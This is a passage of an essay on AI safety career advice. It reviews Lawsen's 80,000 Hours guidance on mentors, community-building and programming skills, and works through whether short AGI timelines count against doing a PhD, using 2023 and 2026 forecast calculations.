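Lawsen told people to prioritise learning in their first few choices, about useful skills and about themselves. Even someone who already knows they're good at one thing should try others. Lawsen also recommended getting good grades, which impress professors at the time and create opportunities later, but admitted some bias as a former teacher. Yadav had picked up the idea online that grades don't matter, and came to regret it.

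Lawsen thought people gave too little weight to who would teach them. While still at 80,000 Hours, Lawsen had probably learned more from Hutchinson than from anyone else at work, partly because it felt safe to admit a mistake and ask what would have been better. It could be worth taking a job that looks quite a bit worse in several other ways to work for a manager like that, especially early on.

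People in a small, young field may have to look outside it for such a mentor. Lawsen gave the example of a student interested in clean air as a defence against pandemics. One possible supervisor shares that interest, but the student knows little else about them. Another works on something less relevant but produces outstanding researchers every year. Lawsen suggested that the student talk to both supervisors' current students, and thought the second supervisor was the right choice more often than people realised.

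Lawsen also recommended well-run employers that have long trained graduates. Many of the people whose quantitative thinking most impressed Lawsen had worked at Jane Street, a trading firm. Lawsen acknowledged that the firm may simply be good at hiring people who were already impressive. A three-person start-up might suit others better because they'd get more responsibility sooner.

This advice is harder to apply to the leading AI companies, where someone could learn a great deal about AI. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours warned that most jobs there may speed up AI before adequate safety measures are in place. It thought jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of governance were much more likely to do good, but found a lot of disagreement even among people with similar views of the risks. Lawsen recommended learning from a researcher in another field only if the research wasn't actively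 harmful, and the same condition seems reasonable for an employer.

### Community-building

Lawsen often met people who thought they couldn't contribute directly to work on AI and should recruit others instead. Some people could have contributed directly but were too busy recruiting. Lawsen described students who were doing extremely well in computer science or maths, and had perhaps published a paper or two, but spent much of their energy running an effective altruism group they didn't enjoy. They felt their coursework wasn't helping anyone. Lawsen thought they should hand the group over if they could and get really good at AI, since running an introductory course for five people probably mattered far less than a slightly better chance of an important breakthrough later.

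Lawsen wasn't against community-building and thought some student groups had had a massive impact, but suspected that most of that impact came from organisers who were keen to do the work. Lawsen thought a brilliant project manager should organise things rather than spend six months on the theory of AI safety. For everyone else, Lawsen suggested asking whether the work builds skills they expect to use later.

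The case for this work has since grown stronger for people who suit it. 80,000 Hours now marks AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on the main problems) as a key bottleneck. But the downsides in its April 2026 review include possibly lower career capital, a less clear career path and, often, lower pay than technical work. A student who dislikes organising would still give up a lot by choosing it.

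### Being too suspicious of pleasant options

Some people reject a good option because they'd enjoy it. A job at a trading firm offers money, status and interesting puzzles, so an altruist may suspect that any argument for taking it is an excuse. Lawsen thought it was right to be careful but wrong to give pay and prestige no weight, since both can help someone do more good later. In a later forum comment, Lawsen advised most people to beware of suspiciously convenient conclusions, and the rest to avoid distrusting them too much.

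Lawsen chose Teach First partly to show a parent that teaching wasn't the easy way out. Lawsen didn't endorse that reason afterwards, but there was also a good reason to choose the programme, since top consultancies recruit people who complete it. Lawsen suggested imagining a potion that makes whatever you choose turn out well for the world, and asking what you'd do if you had it. You probably shouldn't do exactly that, but it helps to know what it is before you rule it out. If guilt makes this difficult, a friend or advisor can help you decide which options to reconsider.

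People also dismissed their own opinions about which problems matter most. They assumed that cleverer people at 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy had already found the answer, so any doubts must be a sign of their own stupidity. Lawsen thought ignoring everyone else and working everything out from scratch would be an even bigger mistake. But he thought people with doubts should spend some time on them, not until they've solved moral philosophy, but until they're comfortable enough with a direction to work hard at it.

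### Is programming still worth learning?

In the 2022 student interview, Lawsen recommended that anyone interested in programming get really good at it. Lawsen said the skill was useful in many careers, including AI safety, and seemed unlikely to become much less useful in the next few years, but added that it's hard to forecast anything that far ahead.

By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The programmer who was too fast for GPT-4 to help would probably have lost that advantage. Lawsen's guess may have held for the first year or two, but it now looks wrong about the skill of writing code quickly. Understanding code still matters, because much of technical AI safety consists of experiments run in software, and a researcher who can't follow the code may not notice that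 an experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

The needs of AI safety organisations support the same conclusion, although the evidence is indirect. 80,000 Hours labels both fieldbuilding and grantmaking as key bottlenecks, and neither is mainly a programming job. These labels are the organisation's own judgement, and a count of the skills employers ask for in job adverts would be better evidence. Technical knowledge still seems valuable when combined with other skills, as in technical AI governance.

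Lawsen's advice later changed. In a forum comment written after leaving 80,000 Hours, Lawsen wrote that it was a good bet to try really hard to find out which AI tools could speed up, automate or improve your work. Lawsen's example was Riley Goodside, known for writing instructions that get more out of AI models, who had kept up with rapid changes in that work because earlier lessons carried over to newer models. A student could combine this with the 2022 advice by building small programs with AI tools, then working out for themselves why each one works or fails.

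## Do short AI timelines count against a PhD?

A PhD can take six years, so someone who expects AGI soon may doubt that it's worth starting one. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) advised people to think mainly about how well they suit a particular PhD, and not to focus too much on the median forecast for AGI. Lawsen wrote the post quickly, as a personal view, and asked for counterarguments.

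### A median isn't a deadline

At the time, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was July 2027. This meant forecasters saw a 50% chance of AGI by then, but only a 7% chance of it arriving in 2027 itself. They gave a 25% chance of it arriving before August 2024 and an 11% chance of it not arriving before 2050.

Lawsen used the same forecast to estimate how much a six-year delay would reduce the value of a career. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, six years away at the time, and a 9% chance that it had already come. If it had not already come, the chance of it coming after January 2029 was 41/91, or 45%. If work is worthless once AGI exists, starting six years late leaves a career with 45% of its value. The delay is worth it if it multiplies your later impact by more than about 2.2.

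This is a shortcut. The 45% is the chance of having any working time left after the delay, but the value of a career also depends on how much time is left. Let T be the number of years until AGI and d the length of the delay, and count every working year before AGI equally. Someone who starts now can expect E[T] useful years, which is the average over all the possible dates. The share of those years that remains after a delay is:

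P(T > d) × E[T − d | T > d] / E[T]

The first term is Lawsen's 45%. The rest compares the years you could expect after the delay, if AGI still hasn't come, with the years you could expect at the start. In general, the two are equal only if the chance of AGI is the same every year and careers have no fixed end.

The delay takes a larger share of your expected working years if the yearly chance of AGI rises over time. If AGI is equally likely to come at any time in the next 12 years, you have six years left on average. There is a 50% chance that it takes more than six years, but after a six-year delay you'd then have only three left on average. The delay leaves you with 25% of your expected working years, so it would have to quadruple your later impact to make up for the loss. A fixed retirement date also increases the share lost, because it takes years off even the longest careers. The share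 is smaller if the yearly chance falls over time.

Lawsen's figures imply a yearly chance that falls over time, from about 12% for the first six years to about 6% from then until 2050. If the chance is steady between the dates Lawsen gave and the career ends in 2050, the delay leaves about 56% of the expected working years, so the PhD needs to multiply later impact by only about 1.8 to make up for it. The shortcut therefore made the delay look worse than these figures imply.

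### How much of a PhD is delay?

Lawsen thought it was badly wrong to treat a PhD as time taken out of a career. It is usually more like a junior research job, although the first year or two of an American PhD often involves a lot of classes. Lawsen pointed out that Collin Burns wrote a notable AI paper in only the second year of a PhD. Some careers also require a PhD. Someone who skips it takes a different path and spends the first couple of years learning its basics, rather than reaching the same job six years sooner.

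What you'd be doing during the PhD can change the answer a lot. Suppose your first six years in a job would be worth half as much as later years, because you'd still be learning. On the 2023 forecast, a PhD that produced nothing useful would then need to multiply your later impact by about 1.4. If your PhD research were worth half as much as the junior job, the figure would be about 1.2. Both "half as much" values are made up for illustration.

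That depends on the programme. Lawsen listed several ways programmes differ, including how supportive the supervisor is, how much direction they give, and how closely the research group works together.

Lawsen also gave reasons against a PhD. An uncertain forecast leaves more chance of AGI coming very early, as well as very late. If AGI does come soon, it will probably be a scaled-up version of current systems, and it's harder to work on the leading models at a university than at a company. A student may not be able to work on anything relevant to alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many jobs don't need a PhD, so it would be a mistake to start one before checking whether you can go straight into the job you want. PhDs can also be very hard emotionally, and Lawsen thought many people shouldn't do one whatever their timelines.

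### Should shorter timelines raise the bar?

Tristan Cook, commenting on the post, agreed about medians and personal fit but didn't think Lawsen had shown that the title was true. Cook argued that because forecasts had been getting shorter, probably fewer people should now do PhDs and those who do should be a better fit. Lawsen replied that the title followed from two claims, that timelines don't change the value of the options much and that fit changes it a great deal. Cook rejected the first. Lawsen also doubted that it made sense to decide centrally how many people should do what, but admitted to not having argued for this.

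I think Cook was right. Each person can apply a higher bar to themselves without anyone planning the whole field. The table uses Lawsen's shortcut to show how much higher the bar would be for a six-year delay with no useful work, assuming the chance of AGI is the same every year.

| Median time until AGI | Chance it takes more than six years | How much the delay must multiply later impact |
|---|---|---|
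| 25 years | 85% | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 81% | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 66% | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 44% | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 25% | 4 |
| 2 years | 12.5% | 8 |

Timelines matter a lot if you expect AGI in three years and hardly at all if you expect it in 20 or 25. Fit could still matter more than timelines, but Lawsen gave no evidence of how large the differences in fit are. The post makes a good case that a median timeline isn't a deadline and that a PhD isn't wasted time, but it doesn't establish the claim in its title for people with short timelines.

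Todd also thought the calculation understated the urgency, because it treats every year of work before AGI as equally valuable. The AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. An extra person matters more while a field is small, so Todd estimated that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to 2.6–6.2 times over a decade, so the top of Todd's range needs faster growth for at least part of the decade. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so even 100 people couldn't do ten years of it in one year.

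Lawsen agreed that this belonged in a fuller model, but said other missing factors favored a PhD. Work after AGI probably wouldn't be worthless. As AGI got closer, people would know more about what it looked like, so their work would be more useful. And a PhD mostly replaces someone's least experienced years, when they'd get less done anyway. Todd accepted that there were reasons for work to become more valuable closer to AGI.

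### Feeling you must work on AI immediately

In the 80,000 Hours interview later that year, Lawsen discussed the wider mistake of rushing into AI work. Someone who expects AGI in the next few decades may have a whole career before it comes, and should still build career capital. Lawsen accepted that you shouldn't spend ten years preparing if you knew AGI was coming in a few years and that all later work would be useless, but people rarely have good reason to be that sure.

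Lawsen's main argument was that you can't help in worlds where AGI comes before you're any good at the work. If you need five years to become useful, you can ignore the worlds where AGI comes in three and prepare for those where it comes later. Rodriguez had felt guilty about not working on AI governance until someone explained that if AGI came that soon, the people who helped would be those already mid-career who had thought about the issues for years.

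This depends on how long it takes to become useful, which can be much less than five years. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* describes exceptionally talented people moving into the field from other quantitative fields in less than a year. In an 80,000 Hours interview in May 2026, Todd said that people were making dramatic career changes within months, and that many organisations needed staff for operations and communications. Someone who has no chance of leading a research team by 2030 may still be able to help by then in another job.

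Lawsen also believed that most useful alignment work would happen very close to AGI, though this is controversial. If AGI were ten years away, it could make sense to spend seven or eight years preparing and two or three working on the problem. Experienced people would be especially useful by then, because the field would be full of newcomers needing guidance. But if AGI may be only four years away, the same argument counts against a PhD that has nothing to do with alignment, because the student would still be training during the years that mattered most.

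Lawsen made an exception for people who already have an offer of the right job. If you want to be a research engineer working on alignment and a good team offers you that job, his advice was to take it. You'd be useful soon if AGI came early, and you'd gain the experience you need if it didn't.

People who couldn't get such a job sometimes took something worse because it was available now. For example, some new graduates turned down a top engineering internship to do independent research. Lawsen had been excited about several people doing independent research, but most were senior researchers switching fields. A new graduate would often work alone with little feedback, and might then struggle to show an employer what they'd learned.

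### What is a PhD good for?

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the 80,000 Hours guide, thinks more people entering the field should do PhDs. Gleave recommends them mainly for future research leads, who come up with their own ideas and decide what to do with the results. A student might need six months to find out an idea doesn't work, while a good supervisor can often see the problem in a meeting. Over several years, the student learns to make the same judgements. Research engineers mostly carry out other people's ideas, and Gleave thinks they learn their skills faster in a job.

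*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a forum post by someone who left a German programme in AI safety, is less encouraging. The writer saw students working alone for months and meeting their supervisor perhaps once a week. The students also knew less than people inside AI companies about which problems were urgent, and most of their papers had no effect on the world. The writer regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, though researchers can still do useful work on smaller models.

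The two agree more than their titles suggest. Both say that a PhD can develop good research judgement, that a bad supervisor can ruin it, and that many people would be better off in a job. They differ mainly on what to do by default. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but this may partly be because PhD programmes admit people who would have become good researchers anyway. Gleave acknowledges that the same may be true of students who did well despite poor supervisors. The other writer points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study how AI models work internally, have no graduate degrees. That shows a PhD isn't essential, but two examples can't show how well people usually do without one.

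Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years. With a ten-year timeline, Gleave wrote, you'd still have around five years left to contribute. A reader objected that "within ten years" includes next year, the same point Lawsen made about medians. Another reader replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every world. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, doing it for half as long could still be worth it.

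### The same calculation in 2026

In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would come after October 2036. If someone starts a six-year delay in December 2026, there's roughly a 40% chance that the system comes after the delay ends. The table below compares this forecast with the one from 2023, using a 27-year career for the fuller calculation.

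| | 2023 forecast | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI taking more than six years | 45% | 40% |
| How much the delay must multiply later impact, using Lawsen's shortcut | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Share of expected working years left | 56% | 46% |
| How much the delay must multiply later impact, using the fuller calculation | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The bar has risen, but not hugely. However, Lawsen didn't name the question behind the 2023 figures, and Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone. The median forecast for that question in 2026 was September 2027, with only a 25% chance of a date after November 2029. On that forecast, the delay would have to multiply later impact by at least nearly three, and probably by much more. This test is probably too strict, because people could still do useful work after such a system arrived.

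Lawsen responded to unreliable forecasts by spreading the probability over a wider range of dates. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone except AI company leaders had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. That is a reason to move the forecast earlier as well as widen it, though the next few years may differ from those 18 months.

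For someone training to do research, the date when AI will be able to do that research may also be more relevant than the date of AGI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly again.

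In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd also discussed AI that can do AI research itself. Jack Clark of Anthropic had given this a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028, when someone who began a PhD in autumn 2027 would be in their second year. Todd thought each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. If those systems could also do alignment research, there would be much less need for people to run experiments, and spending five years learning to do so could turn out to be a poor use of time.

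People would still need to decide which questions matter and whether to trust the answers. In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours lists messy real-world judgement calls among the skills likely to become more valuable, and notes that engineers who review AI-written code are busier than ever. A PhD can teach this judgement, which is Gleave's main reason for recommending one. But the student would have to learn it in time to use it, and AI might become good at it too. A PhD in which the student checks and directs AI systems' research from the first year therefore looks much safer than one that leaves alignment work until afterwards.

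### What 80,000 Hours recommends now

The 80,000 Hours guide still says that whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines, and links to Lawsen's post. It recommends considering a PhD if you want to be a research lead, and looking closely at the topic, the supervisor and whether you work well alone. It says that with a good supervisor and topic, your research could be as useful as anything you'd do in a job at that stage. But the guide calls it only plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s, which seems too relaxed given the 2026 forecasts.

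Todd gave more urgent advice in 2026 but still didn't think everyone should plan for AGI in three years. Someone with ten years' experience in government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Younger people should therefore usually plan for somewhat longer timelines, while established people, who have less to gain from further training, can focus on short ones.

Todd described three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030, before someone starting a PhD in 2027 would normally finish. In the second, automation comes in the early 2030s, around the time that student would graduate. In the third, progress stalls for decades and the student has plenty of time to use their training. A PhD spent purely on building skills looks clearly good only in the third scenario. One that includes useful safety research could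 be worthwhile in all three, if the student had no better job offer.

People who are unsure can apply without committing. A late-2024 forum post, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, estimates that applications take a few days to a few weeks, with fees of around $80 each. Many deadlines fall in December for courses starting the following autumn, so applicants have months to look for jobs and see how AI develops before they decide. They can also leave a PhD early, though the post warns that this may upset their supervisor.

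In the reply to Todd, Lawsen noted that it's easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one. But leaving only helps if the warning comes early enough, and it's too late to switch if a student's timelines shorten because AGI has just arrived. The student would do better to decide beforehand what would make them leave, such as AI systems becoming able to do most of the student's research project.
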